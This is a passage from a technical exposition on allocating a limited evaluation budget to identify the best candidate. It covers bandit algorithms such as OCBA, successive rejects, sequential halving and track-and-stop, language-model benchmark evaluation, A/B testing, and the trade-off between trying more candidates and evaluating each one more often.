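*Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Audibert, Bubeck and Munos, 2010) uses this sum, without the variances, to describe how hard it is to find the best of several options. In the example, the four terms without the common variance are 625, 625, 100 and 11, which add up to 1,361. An equal split has to give every candidate as many evaluations as the hardest comparison needs, so the corresponding figure is $4 \times 625 = 2{,}500$. The difference grows with the number of clearly worse candidates. Sixteen more policies with a 40% success rate would increase the sum by only 13% but multiply the equal-split figure by five.

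### Optimal Computing Budget Allocation

Optimal Computing Budget Allocation (OCBA) turns these quantities into shares of the budget. Chen, Lin, Yücesan and colleagues (2000), in *Simulation Budget Allocation for Further Enhancing the Efficiency of Ordinal Optimization*, developed it for choosing among designs by computer simulation. For the weaker candidates and the best one respectively, it sets

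$$n_i \propto \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\Delta_i^2} \quad (i \neq b), \qquad n_b = \sigma_b \sqrt{\sum_{i \neq b} \frac{n_i^2}{\sigma_i^2}}.$$

The formulas are derived from the chance that candidate $i$ outscores the best one, which is $\Phi\big(-\Delta_i/\sqrt{\sigma_b^2/n_b + \sigma_i^2/n_i}\big)$ for normal noise. The chance of a wrong choice is at most the sum of these terms over all rivals, and OCBA aims to minimize that sum. At the minimum, one more evaluation reduces the sum equally whichever candidate receives it. That condition gives the formula for $n_b$, which includes every rival because evaluating the best candidate improves every comparison. The formula for $n_i$ also needs an approximation, which ignores the noise in the best candidate's score and sets $n_i\Delta_i^2/\sigma_i^2$ equal for all rivals.

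In the example, the rivals have weights of 625, 100 and 11, and the best policy has a weight of $\sqrt{625^2 + 100^2 + 11^2} \approx 633$. Dividing each weight by the total gives shares of 46% for the best policy, 46% for the second, 7% for the third and 1% for the fourth. With 2,000 evaluations, these shares raise the chance of picking the best policy from 91% to 95%. An equal split would need about 3,050 evaluations to reach 95%.

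OCBA assumes independent, normally distributed noise and known means and variances. *A Budget-Adaptive Allocation Rule for Optimal Computing Budget Allocation* (2023) states that the standard set-up also assumes a single best candidate. If two candidates tie for best, the gap between their means is zero and the formula cannot be applied.

The best shares also depend on the size of the budget. *Optimal Simulation Budget Allocation Under Unknown Sampling Variance* (2025) explains that, for very large budgets, the chance of a wrong choice falls only as fast as the chance of error in the pairwise comparison with the best candidate where that chance falls most slowly. The ideal shares therefore make the chance of error fall at the same rate in every comparison. In the example, these shares are 47.8%, 47.6%, 4.1% and 0.4%, which would leave 9 of 2,000 evaluations for the fourth policy. At that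 budget, they find the best policy about 90% of the time, slightly less often than an equal split. OCBA's rougher formula finds it 95% of the time, and moving about 70 more evaluations from the top two policies to the other two would raise that to almost 96%. *A Budget-Adaptive Allocation Rule* derives shares that change with the budget.

### Gaps that nobody knows yet

There is an obvious circularity here: a team that knew the gaps would already know which candidate was best. The usual solution is to start with a pilot round and keep updating the estimates. *Analyzing and provably improving fixed budget ranking and selection algorithms* (2018) sets out the procedure:

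1. Evaluate every candidate $n_0$ times, and compute its mean and variance.
2. Treat the candidate with the highest mean as the best, and put the estimated gaps and variances into the OCBA formulas.
3. Release a fixed number of further evaluations and distribute them so as to bring each candidate closer to its new share.
4. Update the estimates, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the budget runs out.

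Suppose a pilot evaluates each of the four policies 50 times, and they pass 64%, 70%, 62% and 38% of the time. The second policy leads, although the first is the true best. This would happen in about a third of such pilots. The estimated gaps to the second policy are 0.06 for the first, 0.08 for the third and 0.32 for the fourth. The formulas then give 42% of the budget to the second policy and 36% to the first. The pilot ranked these two in the wrong order, but they still get most of the evaluations, which can correct the ranking.

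A pilot of five evaluations per policy is much riskier. The best policy passes two or fewer of its first five runs 16% of the time. If the second-best passes four, the estimated gap is at least 0.4, and the best policy then receives hardly any more evaluations to correct the estimate. A larger total budget doesn't make this bad start less likely, so the pilot should grow with the budget. Pass-or-fail scores also need a minimum value for the variance estimate, as with ROBIN-HOOD.

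### Dropping the weakest in rounds

A team can avoid estimating gaps by repeatedly dropping the candidates with the lowest scores. Successive rejects, which Audibert and colleagues introduced, drops one at a time. With $k$ candidates and a fixed budget $B$, it has $k-1$ phases, and it computes the schedule in advance:

$$L = \frac12 + \sum_{i=2}^{k}\frac1i, \qquad n_j = \left\lceil \frac{B-k}{L\,(k+1-j)} \right\rceil.$$

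1. In phase $j$, evaluate each surviving candidate until it has had $n_j$ evaluations in total.
2. Drop the survivor with the lowest mean.
3. After the last phase, choose the one that remains.

For four policies and 2,000 evaluations, $L$ is 1.583. The rule drops one policy once all four have 316 evaluations each, drops another once the remaining three have 421 each, and chooses between the last two once they have 631 each.

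Its guarantee uses a close relative of $H$. Sort the gaps from smallest to largest, counting the best candidate's as the first, and let $H_2$ be the largest value of $i/\Delta_{(i)}^2$. For any scores between 0 and 1,

$$\Pr(\text{wrong choice}) \le \frac{k(k-1)}{2}\exp\!\left(-\frac{B-k}{L\,H_2}\right).$$

The error falls exponentially with the budget, and Audibert and colleagues show that this rate is the best possible up to a logarithmic factor. But the bound is too conservative for planning a particular test. Here $H_2$ is 1,250, so the bound guarantees a 95% chance of finding the best candidate only with about 9,500 evaluations, while the bell-curve approximation suggests around 2,500 are enough.

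Sequential halving, which Karnin, Koren and Somekh published in 2013, has fewer and larger rounds:

1. Divide the budget equally among $\lceil\log_2 k\rceil$ rounds.
2. In each round, divide that round's evaluations equally among the survivors.
3. Drop the half with the lowest means, and continue until one candidate remains.

Its chance of error is at most $3\log_2 k\,\exp\big(-B/(8H_2\log_2 k)\big)$. The factor in front grows much more slowly with the number of candidates than $k(k-1)/2$ does, which helps with large pools. For only four policies, the constant 8 makes this bound even more cautious than the one for successive rejects. The original analysis uses only the scores from the current round to decide whom to drop, but a team can keep the earlier scores, as in this comparison:

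| Rule, with 2,000 evaluations | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.40 | Chance of picking the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 91% |
| Successive rejects | 631 | 631 | 421 | 316 | 93% |
| Sequential halving | 750 | 750 | 250 | 250 | 94% |
| OCBA with the true gaps | 925 | 913 | 146 | 16 | 95% |

The counts for the two elimination rules assume that the rules drop policies in the right order, which they usually do. Both rules achieve roughly half or more of OCBA's improvement without requiring knowledge of the gaps.

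### Stopping at a chosen confidence level

Instead of fixing the budget, a team can fix the acceptable chance of error $\delta$ and continue until the evidence is strong enough. LUCB, short for lower and upper confidence bounds, is a simple rule of this kind from Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues (2012). It works as follows:

1. Compute a confidence interval for every candidate's true quality.
2. Take the candidate with the highest mean as the leader, and the other candidate with the highest upper bound as the challenger.
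3. Stop if the leader's lower bound is above the challenger's upper bound.
4. Otherwise, evaluate both once more and return to step 1.

If the intervals are wide enough to allow for repeated checking, the final leader is the best candidate with probability at least $1-\delta$. For scores between 0 and 1, the expected number of evaluations is of order $H\log(H/\delta)$, where $H$ leaves out the variances. If the team accepts any candidate within $\varepsilon$ of the best, it can stop as soon as the intervals overlap by less than $\varepsilon$, so a near-tie can't prolong the test forever.

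The usual intervals are very wide, extending $\sqrt{\ln(5kt^4/4\delta)/(2n_i)}$ on either side of the mean after $t$ rounds. For the four policies and $\delta = 0.05$, LUCB would stop only after roughly 120,000 evaluations.

Track-and-stop, which Garivier and Kaufmann published in 2016, comes closer to the theoretical minimum. They derived a lower bound on the number of evaluations that any rule needs if it keeps its error below $\delta$ for every possible set of candidates. For normal noise with equal variance and shares $w_i$ of the evaluations, the bound is

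$$\mathbb{E}[\text{evaluations}] \ge T^*(1-2\delta)\ln\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}, \qquad \frac{1}{T^*} = \max_w \min_{i \ne b} \frac{\Delta_i^2}{2\sigma^2(1/w_b + 1/w_i)}.$$

In the example, $T^*$ is about 1,200, so the minimum for 95% confidence is about 3,200 evaluations. The shares that achieve the maximum are the same as the large-budget shares above. Track-and-stop tries to match them:

1. Compute the ideal shares as if the current estimates were correct.
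2. Evaluate the candidate furthest below its share, unless another has had fewer than about $\sqrt t$ of the $t$ evaluations so far. In that case, evaluate the neglected one.
3. For each rival, square the leader's lead in standard errors and divide by two.
4. Stop when the smallest of these numbers passes a threshold that grows slowly with $t$.

The forced evaluations in step 2 ensure that a good candidate with poor early scores keeps being evaluated. Track-and-stop keeps the chance of error below $\delta$, and as $\delta$ approaches zero, its average number of evaluations divided by $\ln(1/\delta)$ approaches $T^*$, the lowest possible value, though the ratio is higher at ordinary confidence levels. With the threshold $\ln(2(k-1)t/\delta)$, which Garivier and Kaufmann proved safe for pass-or-fail scores, the four-policy test would take about 17,500 evaluations and stop when the leader was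 5.4 standard errors ahead.

These numbers are so much larger than 2,500 because the guarantee is stronger. A fixed-confidence rule has to limit errors even if the gap were much smaller than it really is, and even though it checks the results after every run. A fixed budget is usually more useful to a team with a deadline, but the additional evaluations may be worthwhile if the team needs to certify its choice.

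### Why reward-maximizing rules fit poorly

The best-known bandit algorithms are designed to minimize the reward lost during the test, which suits the earlier trial on gravely ill patients. An upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule, for example, picks the option with the highest value of $\hat\mu_i + \sqrt{2\ln t/n_i}$, where the second term is a bonus that is larger for options with fewer observations.

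Over a long test, UCB gives nearly all evaluations to the leading candidate, and the number it gives each weaker candidate grows only with the logarithm of the budget. Even a version tuned to the variance in the example would give the second policy about 3,300 of 100,000 evaluations, while OCBA would give it almost 46,000. Noise in the second policy's score then limits the comparison between the top two, so the chance of a wrong choice falls as a power of the budget instead of exponentially. Bubeck and colleagues prove that, in general, the less reward a rule gives up during the test, the worse its final choice can be.

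In a short test, however, UCB's standard bonus is so large that it spreads the budget too evenly. After one policy has received 500 of 2,000 evaluations, its bonus is about 0.17, four times the gap between the top two policies.

UCB-E, also from Audibert and colleagues, adapts the method to finding the best candidate. It replaces $2\ln t$ with a constant $a$ proportional to the budget. For scores between 0 and 1, and with $H$ again excluding the variances, the error is at most $2Bk\,e^{-2a/25}$ if $a$ is no larger than $25(B-k)/(36H)$. The circularity returns because the right $a$ depends on the unknown gaps. Audibert and Bubeck identify this as UCB-E's drawback compared with successive rejects, which has nothing to tune.

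### Candidates that share items

All the rules so far treat the candidates' scores as independent. Evaluating candidates on the same items makes their scores correlated, so part of the item noise cancels in comparisons, as in the paired tests described earlier. Adaptive allocation complicates this because it evaluates some candidates more often than others.

Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, solve this with one fixed list of items. Whenever the rule selects a candidate, that candidate takes the next item on the list. One with 150 evaluations has then seen exactly the first 150 items of another with 900, which is the largest possible overlap. Their model splits a score into the candidate's quality, the item's difficulty with variance $\sigma_d^2$, and independent noise with variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. For two candidates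 with $n' \le n$ evaluations, the difference between their means has variance

$$\sigma_d^2\left(\frac{1}{n'} - \frac1n\right) + \sigma_\varepsilon^2\left(\frac{1}{n'} + \frac1n\right).$$

When two policies are evaluated equally often on the same items, the difficulty term cancels out of the difference between their average scores. Suppose difficulty makes up half the variance in the four-policy example, and the top two policies have 920 evaluations each. Sharing items then lowers the standard error of their difference from 2.2 points to 1.6 and raises the chance of ordering them correctly from 96% to 99%. It also halves the number of evaluations needed for a given accuracy.

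When one candidate has more evaluations than the other, some of the noise from item difficulty remains. The team can compare the two only on the items they share, but that discards the additional evaluations and helps only if $\sigma_d^2$ is larger than $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. Zouhar and colleagues instead estimate each candidate's quality and each item's difficulty from all the scores so far, use these estimates to fill in the missing scores, and average over the full list.

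Evaluating classifiers on the same items can also reduce the number of labels needed when the predictions are already available and only the correct answers are expensive. Kuboyama (2026) points out in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* that an item can't change the candidates' order by accuracy if they all predict the same label for it. A team comparing two classifiers that disagree on 1,200 of 10,000 items therefore has to label at most 1,200. In Kuboyama's 108 comparisons on nine datasets, labelling the disagreements settled every choice by accuracy, but none by a measure that penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, because two classifiers can make the same mistake with different confidence.

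### Evidence from language models

The savings can amount to a lot of money. A single evaluation of a model on GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, can cost up to \$2,829, according to *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano, 2026). The paper's method, PULSE, combines UCB-E with predictions of the unmeasured scores.

The predictions rely on patterns in a table of results with a row for each model and a column for each question. PULSE describes each model and each question by a short list of numbers, and uses how well the two lists match to predict whether the model will answer the question correctly. It learns the numbers for the questions from older models' results, and fits the numbers for new models as their scores come in.

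Predictions can be wrong in a consistent direction, so PULSE corrects them using questions that it draws at random. Let $N$ be the number of questions, $O$ the set that a model has already answered, $U$ the rest, $s_j$ the true scores and $p_j$ the predictions. After drawing a question $r$ from $U$, PULSE estimates the model's accuracy as

$$\frac1N\left[\sum_{j \in O} s_j + \lambda\sum_{j \in U} p_j + |U|\,(s_r - \lambda p_r)\right].$$

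The last term makes the estimate correct on average. If a model has answered 70 of its first 100 questions correctly, and the predictions add up to 650 correct answers on the other 900 when the true number is 600, the correction averages $-50$ with $\lambda = 1$. The estimate then averages the true accuracy, $(70 + 650 - 50)/1000 = 0.67$. A single correction is very noisy, so PULSE averages over many steps. The weight $\lambda$ controls how much the estimate relies on the predictions. With the ideal weight, a correlation of $\rho$ between predictions and true scores multiplies the variance of the correction by $1-\rho^2$.

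Tolochinsky and colleagues tested PULSE on stored results from about 2,200 models on six benchmarks, which they combined into two question sets, one of 12,000 and one of 9,500. Running every model on the larger set would take about 26 million calls, and they capped the experiments at 540,800. They also built harder and easier pools of 1,000 strong models in which the top two differed by about 1, 2 or 3 percentage points. To find the best model 95% of the time, PULSE needed up to 46% fewer calls than UCB-E. A version that treated predictions as real scores did worse than UCB-E throughout, which supports the need for the correction.

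The 46% measures what predictions add to a method that is already adaptive. Tolochinsky and colleagues didn't compare PULSE with an equal split or successive rejects. They also used $a = 1$ for every method without tuning it to the difficulty. At that setting, their theorem's bound on the chance of error is above 1, so the evidence for PULSE comes from the experiments. PULSE also needs a large table of past results on the same questions, which a team with a new private test won't have. Because each model had one stored score per question, the experiments don't include the variation between repeated answers.

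Zouhar and colleagues studied human evaluation of machine translation by replaying 37 campaigns from WMT, an annual translation competition. Each campaign had about 15 systems and 570 items, and together they had 290,000 human scores. They measured success by how closely the estimated ranking agreed with the ranking from all the data, with most of the weight on the top places.

Finding the ideal set of evaluations is NP-hard, even for someone who can see all the scores in advance. This means that no known method solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with its size. The proof encodes a classic packing problem in specially constructed scores, so it doesn't imply that good allocations are hard to find for real data.

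Rank-weighted sampling, the simpler of Zouhar and colleagues' two new rules, evaluates every system on five items, then draws the next system at random with probability proportional to 1 divided by its current rank. For four systems in the correct order, the shares are 48%, 24%, 16% and 12%. Zouhar and colleagues prove these shares optimal when all systems have the same variance and the importance of a system is 1 divided by its squared rank. Much like Neyman allocation, the shares minimize a weighted sum of variances instead of ranking errors, so the rule ignores the gaps between systems' scores and keeps evaluating a leader that is far ahead.

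Confusion minimization takes the gaps into account. For each pair of systems, it uses the current means and variances to calculate how certain their order is. It then evaluates the system for which one more score would increase this certainty most, counting pairs near the top more heavily. These are the average results over a range of budgets, where 1 means perfect agreement with the full ranking:

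| Rule | Top-weighted agreement | Unweighted agreement | Top-weighted, easy items first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 0.924 | 0.892 | 0.873 |
| Ordinary UCB | 0.943 | 0.898 | 0.896 |
| Successive rejects | 0.949 | 0.878 | 0.749 |
| Confusion minimization | 0.950 | 0.881 | 0.803 |
| Rank-weighted sampling | 0.951 | 0.885 | 0.849 |

An agreement of 0.924 means that 3.8% of the pairs, weighted by importance, are in the wrong order. Rank-weighted sampling reduces this to about 2.5%. The best three rules differ too little to matter much. When every place counts the same, all three rank the systems slightly worse than an equal split does, because they give the weaker systems fewer evaluations. A team publishing a full leaderboard may therefore prefer to divide its budget equally.

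Sequential halving scored 0.937, lower than ordinary UCB. UCB's bonus for a neglected system keeps growing, so it eventually returns to every system and all the means converge to their true values. Zouhar and colleagues describe UCB as inconsistent, meaning that its ranking might never become correct however large the budget, but their theorem doesn't show this because it doesn't cover UCB.

### Where adaptive allocation gains little or goes wrong

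Distinguishing between nearly tied top candidates takes up most of the budget. If the second of the four policies succeeded 69% of the time instead of 66%, OCBA would give more than 99% of the evaluations to the top two, which would differ by only one percentage point. Setting a tolerance $\varepsilon$ avoids this and is the right choice when the aim is low simple regret.

The savings also shrink when many candidates are about equally good, because few are clearly worse and can be evaluated less. In the earlier example of one policy at 65% and seven at 60%, allocating evaluations by OCBA using the true gaps would raise the chance of finding the best policy only from 79% to 80%.

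Elimination rules can't bring back a good candidate they have dropped by mistake. Suppose sequential halving starts with 64 policies and 2,000 evaluations in total, so that each policy gets five in the first round. If the best policy succeeds 70% of the time and all the others 50%, the rule drops the best one in that round about one time in six. To reduce this risk, a team can lengthen the first round, admit fewer candidates, or use a rule such as rank-weighted sampling, which never excludes a candidate completely.

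The order of the items matters because candidates stop at different points on the list. If the easy items come first, the strongest candidates go on to harder ones and their averages fall, while a candidate that stopped early keeps an average inflated by easy items. In the translation data, this order reduced the top-weighted agreement of successive rejects from 0.949 to 0.749, far below that of an equal split. Correcting for item difficulty with the additive model raised it to 0.912. A random order avoids the problem without any model. Human raters can introduce a similar effect. Zouhar and colleagues warn that raters may become stricter as the weaker systems drop out, because they then see mostly good translations.

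Finally, average scores become biased when the number of evaluations depends on the scores. Suppose a policy with a true success rate of 60% is evaluated 50 times, then another 50 times only if its average so far is at least 60%. When evaluation stops early, the average is about 6.3 points too low. When it continues, the final average is still about 2.5 points too high, because the second batch only dilutes the high first average. Over both cases the bias is about $-1.4$ points. Ordinary confidence intervals ignore this dependence, but those in PULSE and LUCB allow for it. Choosing a candidate for its high score also makes that score an overestimate, so a team that wants to report the candidate's quality should evaluate it again on new items.

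## Is it better to try more candidates or to evaluate each one more?

The last section assumed a fixed list of candidates, but a team can often make more. A language model writes another prompt or response in seconds, and another training run produces another policy. Each new candidate might be better than all the others, but evaluating it leaves fewer evaluations for the others, which makes the team more likely to pick one that was merely lucky. If the team has a budget of $B$ evaluations and evaluates each of $k$ candidates $n$ times, it must choose $k$ and $n$ so that $kn = B$.

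### The expected quality of the winner

Suppose the candidates' true qualities follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\tau$, called the spread, and each evaluation adds normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. A candidate's average score then has variance $\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n$. Reliability is the share of that variance that comes from true differences between candidates:

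$$\rho = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n}.$$

Let $\kappa_k$ be the expected maximum of $k$ independent standard normal values, which is 1.03 for four values, 1.77 for 16 and 2.34 for 64. The top average score then exceeds $\mu_0$ by $\kappa_k\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2/n}$ on average, which equals $\kappa_k\tau/\sqrt\rho$. Part of that lead is luck. Under these assumptions, a candidate's expected true quality lies only a fraction $\rho$ of the way from $\mu_0$ to its average score, so

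$$\mathbb{E}[\text{true quality of the winner}] = \mu_0 + \rho\cdot\frac{\kappa_k\tau}{\sqrt\rho} = \mu_0 + \kappa_k\,\tau\sqrt\rho.$$

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) derives the same result for language models that rewrite their own instructions. The paper relates it to the breeder's equation, which predicts how much of the measured advantage of selected animals or plants appears in the next generation.

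More candidates increase $\kappa_k$ but reduce $\rho$, because each gets fewer evaluations. With a budget of 64 and a true spread of 1, the winner's expected quality above the mean is:

| Candidates | Evaluations of each | Noise 2 | Noise 1 | Noise 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| 8 | 8 | 1.16 | 1.34 | 1.40 |
| 16 | 4 | **1.25** | 1.58 | 1.71 |
| 32 | 2 | 1.19 | **1.69** | 1.95 |
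| 64 | 1 | 1.05 | 1.66 | **2.10** |

The best number of candidates rises from 16 to 32 when the noise halves, and to 64 when it halves again. The exact number hardly matters near the best value. With noise 2, anything from 8 to 32 candidates gives at least 93% of the maximum.

At the best $k$, the percentage gain in $\kappa_k$ from one more candidate equals the percentage loss in $\sqrt\rho$, which gives

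$$\frac{d\ln\kappa_k}{d\ln k} = \frac{1-\rho}{2}.$$

The left side is about 0.27 near 16 candidates, so the best reliability is about 0.46. It is about 0.10 near 400 candidates, so the best reliability is close to 0.8. A team choosing among a few dozen candidates can therefore aim for a reliability slightly above 0.5, and should aim higher when the pool is much larger. If the budget in the noise-2 example were 6,400 instead of 64, the best plan would be roughly 400 candidates with 16 evaluations each.

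A team can estimate reliability by subtracting the part due to noise from the variance of the candidates' average scores. When Hu and Tang tested this on prompt rewriting, the error of an estimate from a single run with 16 items had a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.21, so such an estimate is only a rough guide. When all candidates attempt the same items, errors they share don't affect their order, so $\sigma$ should include only the error specific to each candidate. In Hu and Tang's runs, this error made up about half of the noise variance in a comparison with the existing instruction, and the rewrites shared the rest.

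### When candidates are expensive to make

Suppose that making a candidate costs as much as $g$ evaluations. The constraint becomes $k(g+n) = B$. For a budget of 64 and noise 2, the winner's expected quality is now:

| Cost of making one candidate | 4 candidates | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 1.16 | **1.25** | 1.19 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 1.14 | **1.16** | 0.93 | – |
| 3 | 0.90 | **1.06** | 0.79 | – | – |
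| 7 | **0.86** | 0.64 | – | – | – |

As candidates require more resources, it becomes better to try fewer of them and evaluate each one more. For large $g$, the best $n$ grows roughly with the square root of $g$, much as the best number of repeats per item grew with the square root of the resources the item required.

For policies, the answer also depends on the compute needed to train each one. Suppose a training method produces policies whose true success rates average 60%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A single pass-or-fail score has a standard deviation of about 49 points. If training took no compute, 4,000 evaluations would be best spread over around 30 policies. Picking the top scorer from 32 policies with 125 evaluations each gives a policy 7.8 points above average, compared with 6.5 points for eight policies with 500 each.

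But if training one policy costs as much as 1,000 evaluations, training eight and evaluating each 500 times costs as much as 12,000 evaluations. For the same money, the team could have six policies with 1,000 evaluations each (6.1 points), nine with 333 each (6.5) or ten with 200 each (6.3). Eight is close to the best choice. Training the 32 policies would alone cost as much as 32,000 evaluations.

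### Keeping every improvement

Changes to a website, or to separate parts of a training recipe, can often be adopted together, so a team doesn't always have to pick one winner. Economists and statisticians have studied this version of the problem for online experiments, known as A/B tests, in which a firm shows a new feature to some users and compares them with the rest. The firm divides a fixed pool of users among its ideas and adopts every idea that it expects to be an improvement.

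Most ideas at mature firms do no good, so let the average idea be worse than the current system by $d$. After a test, the firm's best estimate of an idea's effect is a weighted average of the result and $-d$. Before the test, that estimate has a standard deviation of $\tau\sqrt\rho$, the same quantity as in the formula for the winner. The firm adopts the idea if the estimate is above zero. Azevedo, Mao and colleagues (2020), in *The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors*, show that the expected gain from one test is then

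$$f(n) = \tau\sqrt\rho\;\phi(z) - d\,\Phi(-z), \qquad z = \frac{d}{\tau\sqrt\rho},$$

where $\phi$ is the height of the standard normal curve. For very small $n$, even a good result can't overcome the low expectations, so the test is almost worthless. The value of a test therefore rises slowly at first, then quickly, and finally levels off.

*Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues, 2024) uses this shape to find the best number of tests. The firm should choose the test size $n$ that maximizes $f(n)/n$, the gain per user, and run as many tests of that size as its pool of users allows. A firm with twice as many users should run twice as many tests of the same size, as long as it has enough ideas to test.

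In an example from Azevedo, Mao and colleagues, a chain of 1,000 shops gains about nine times as much from testing 27 ideas in 37 shops each as from testing one idea in all of them. The chain's ideas change revenue by −5% on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the noise in one shop's result has a standard deviation of 30 points. Testing one idea in all 1,000 shops has an expected gain of 0.4% of revenue. The expected gain per shop is highest when each idea is tested in about 37 shops. Each of those tests gains 0.13%, so 27 of them gain 3.5% in total. This assumes that ideas are free and their effects add up.

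A firm with only one idea needs a larger test. If testing in every shop would cost 1% of revenue, the best size is 110 shops. A standard power calculation, which fixes the chance of detecting a chosen effect, gives 890, and a test of that size loses about half a percent of revenue on average.

Sudijono and colleagues applied the method to three experimentation programs at Netflix, in which most effects were close to zero. They conclude that the company should test many more ideas with fewer users each, and accept weaker evidence than the usual 5% significance level requires. This assumes that testing uses no resources besides users, and they note that the conclusion is less clear when it does.

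The number of candidates matters more when several can be deployed together than when only one can, because a second good candidate can add to the first without having to beat it.

### When a few candidates are far better

Very good candidates are extremely rare under a normal distribution. Suppose instead that 98% of candidates have a quality of 0 and 2% are breakthroughs with a quality of 7. The spread is still about 1, so with noise 2 the earlier formula would again give 16 candidates. But 16 candidates include a breakthrough only 28% of the time. With 64 candidates the chance is 73%, and a breakthrough is so much better than the rest that a single evaluation is usually enough to identify it. The winner's expected quality is about 1.9 with 16 candidates, 3.3 with 32 and 4.7 with 64.

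*A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) formalizes this tradeoff for firms that keep every improvement. It uses a tail coefficient $\alpha$ to describe how rare large effects are. Doubling a large threshold makes effects above it $2^\alpha$ times rarer, so a low $\alpha$ means that very large effects are comparatively common.

In an earlier version of the paper, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *A/B Testing*, give a short argument for why the answer depends on whether $\alpha$ is above or below 3. Suppose a firm adopts an idea only if its result is at least five standard errors above zero. It will then catch nearly every idea whose true effect exceeds seven standard errors. If the noise of one observation is $\sigma$, the value of these ideas is proportional to

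$$\int_{7\sigma/\sqrt n}^{\infty}\delta\cdot\delta^{-(\alpha+1)}\,d\delta \;\propto\; n^{(\alpha-1)/2},$$

so the value of one more user is proportional to $n^{(\alpha-3)/2}$. When $\alpha$ is below 3, the first few users are the most valuable, and the firm should test every idea, with small samples if users are scarce. When $\alpha$ is above 3, the first few users are worth almost nothing, and a firm with few users should test a few ideas thoroughly.

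The 2018 version estimates $\alpha$ from about 1,500 experiments on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, with about 20 million users each. The estimate was 1.15 for the share of searches in which users found what they wanted. Running 20% more experiments, each with fewer users, would raise the expected gain by about 18%. But the estimates were 4.0 and 3.8 for two measures of long-run engagement, which experiments can hardly shift. The right test size at a single firm can therefore depend on which outcome it measures. The paper also warns against applying the Bing results to newer products or other fields.

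AI candidates may not have the same kind of tail. A success rate can't exceed 100%, so a policy that already succeeds 95% of the time can improve by at most five percentage points. In Hu and Tang's prompt-rewriting runs, the long tail was at the low end, with a few catastrophic rewrites and none that were correspondingly good. Catastrophic rewrites increase the measured spread, and so the estimated reliability, but they are easy to reject and don't make the best candidate any better. A team can keep them from inflating the estimate by measuring the spread among the better half of its candidates.

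### When the highest score is a bad guide

Noise can have long tails too. Suppose the evaluator misreads an output once in a hundred evaluations and adds 20 points to its score. With 64 candidates evaluated once each, there is a 47% chance that at least one gets the extra points, and a candidate that gets them almost always wins, regardless of its quality. In the example with spread 1 and noise 2, this lowers the winner's expected quality from 1.05 to about 0.6.

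With 16 candidates and four evaluations each, averaging gives little protection, since one misreading still adds 5 points to a candidate's average. The median works much better because a single misreading hardly changes it, although it uses normal scores slightly less efficiently. Choosing by median gives a winner with an expected quality of about 1.2. A team whose evaluator occasionally fails should therefore evaluate each candidate at least three or four times, even when the formula favours one evaluation each.

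Differences in noise between candidates cause a similar problem. Suppose 60 candidates have almost exact scores, while four have noise with a standard deviation of 10. The best of the 60 is typically 2.3 above the mean. But about seven times out of eight, one of the four noisy candidates gets the highest score, and its true quality averages only about 0.1 above the mean. The adaptive rules in the last section can create these differences because they stop evaluating some candidates early.

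If the team knows the distribution of true quality, it can correct each score for its noise and choose the candidate with the highest expected quality. *Reward Selection with Noisy Observations* (Azizzadenesheli, Dang and colleagues, 2026) covers the case where the team knows each candidate's noise but not that distribution. It proves that choosing the highest score can be arbitrarily bad compared with the best possible rule. Subtracting a fixed multiple of each candidate's noise from its score can be just as bad, because a multiple large enough to exclude the noisiest candidates also penalizes good candidates with moderate noise.

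Their alternative is to ignore the noisiest candidates. The rule draws a random fraction between 0 and 1, keeps that fraction of the candidates with the least noise, and chooses the highest score among them. The cut-off is random because how much noise is too much depends on the unknown spread of true quality. If a share $c$ of the candidates has low enough noise, the rule achieves at least $c^2/20$ of the expected quality of the truly best candidate, measured on a scale that starts at zero. For $c = 1/2$ that is only 1/80, so the guarantee does not predict how well the rule will perform. However, it holds for any number of candidates, and the other two rules have no such guarantee.

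When the noise in every candidate's score is normal with the same variance, the candidate with the highest score is always the best choice. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues show with an example that this isn't true of all noise. If true quality is either −1 or +1 and the noise is either −10 or +10, a candidate that scores −9 must have quality +1, so it is better than one that scores 9, which must have quality −1.

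### Spending the budget in stages

A team can also try many candidates and re-evaluate only the promising ones. In the noise-2 example, it could evaluate 32 candidates once each, then evaluate the eight that score highest four more times each. This uses the same 64 evaluations, and the winner's expected quality is about 1.45, compared with 1.25 for the best equal split. The elimination rules described earlier work the same way, but here the team also has to choose how many candidates to start with.

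Bandit theorists call this the infinitely-many-armed problem, because the supply of slot machines never runs out. The answer depends on how common nearly perfect candidates are. Suppose quality has an upper limit, and a new candidate falls within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of it with a probability of about $\varepsilon^\beta$. A larger $\beta$ makes such candidates rarer. The best of $k$ candidates is then about $k^{-1/\beta}$ below the limit, and the error in an average of $n$ scores is about $n^{-1/2}$. An equal split does best when these two are the same size, which happens at

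$$k \approx B^{\beta/(\beta+2)}, \qquad \text{shortfall} \approx B^{-1/(\beta+2)}.$$

*Simple Regret for Infinitely Many Armed Bandits* (Carpentier and Valko, 2015) shows that adaptive evaluation reduces the shortfall to about $B^{-1/2}$ if $\beta$ is at most 2, and to about $B^{-1/\beta}$ if it is larger, apart from logarithmic factors. If quality is spread evenly up to the limit, $\beta$ is 1. A million evaluations then give a shortfall of about 0.01 with an equal split and 0.001 with adaptive evaluation, ignoring constants. When $\beta$ is above 2, the shortfall shrinks at about the same rate as if the team used every evaluation on a new candidate and there were no noise.

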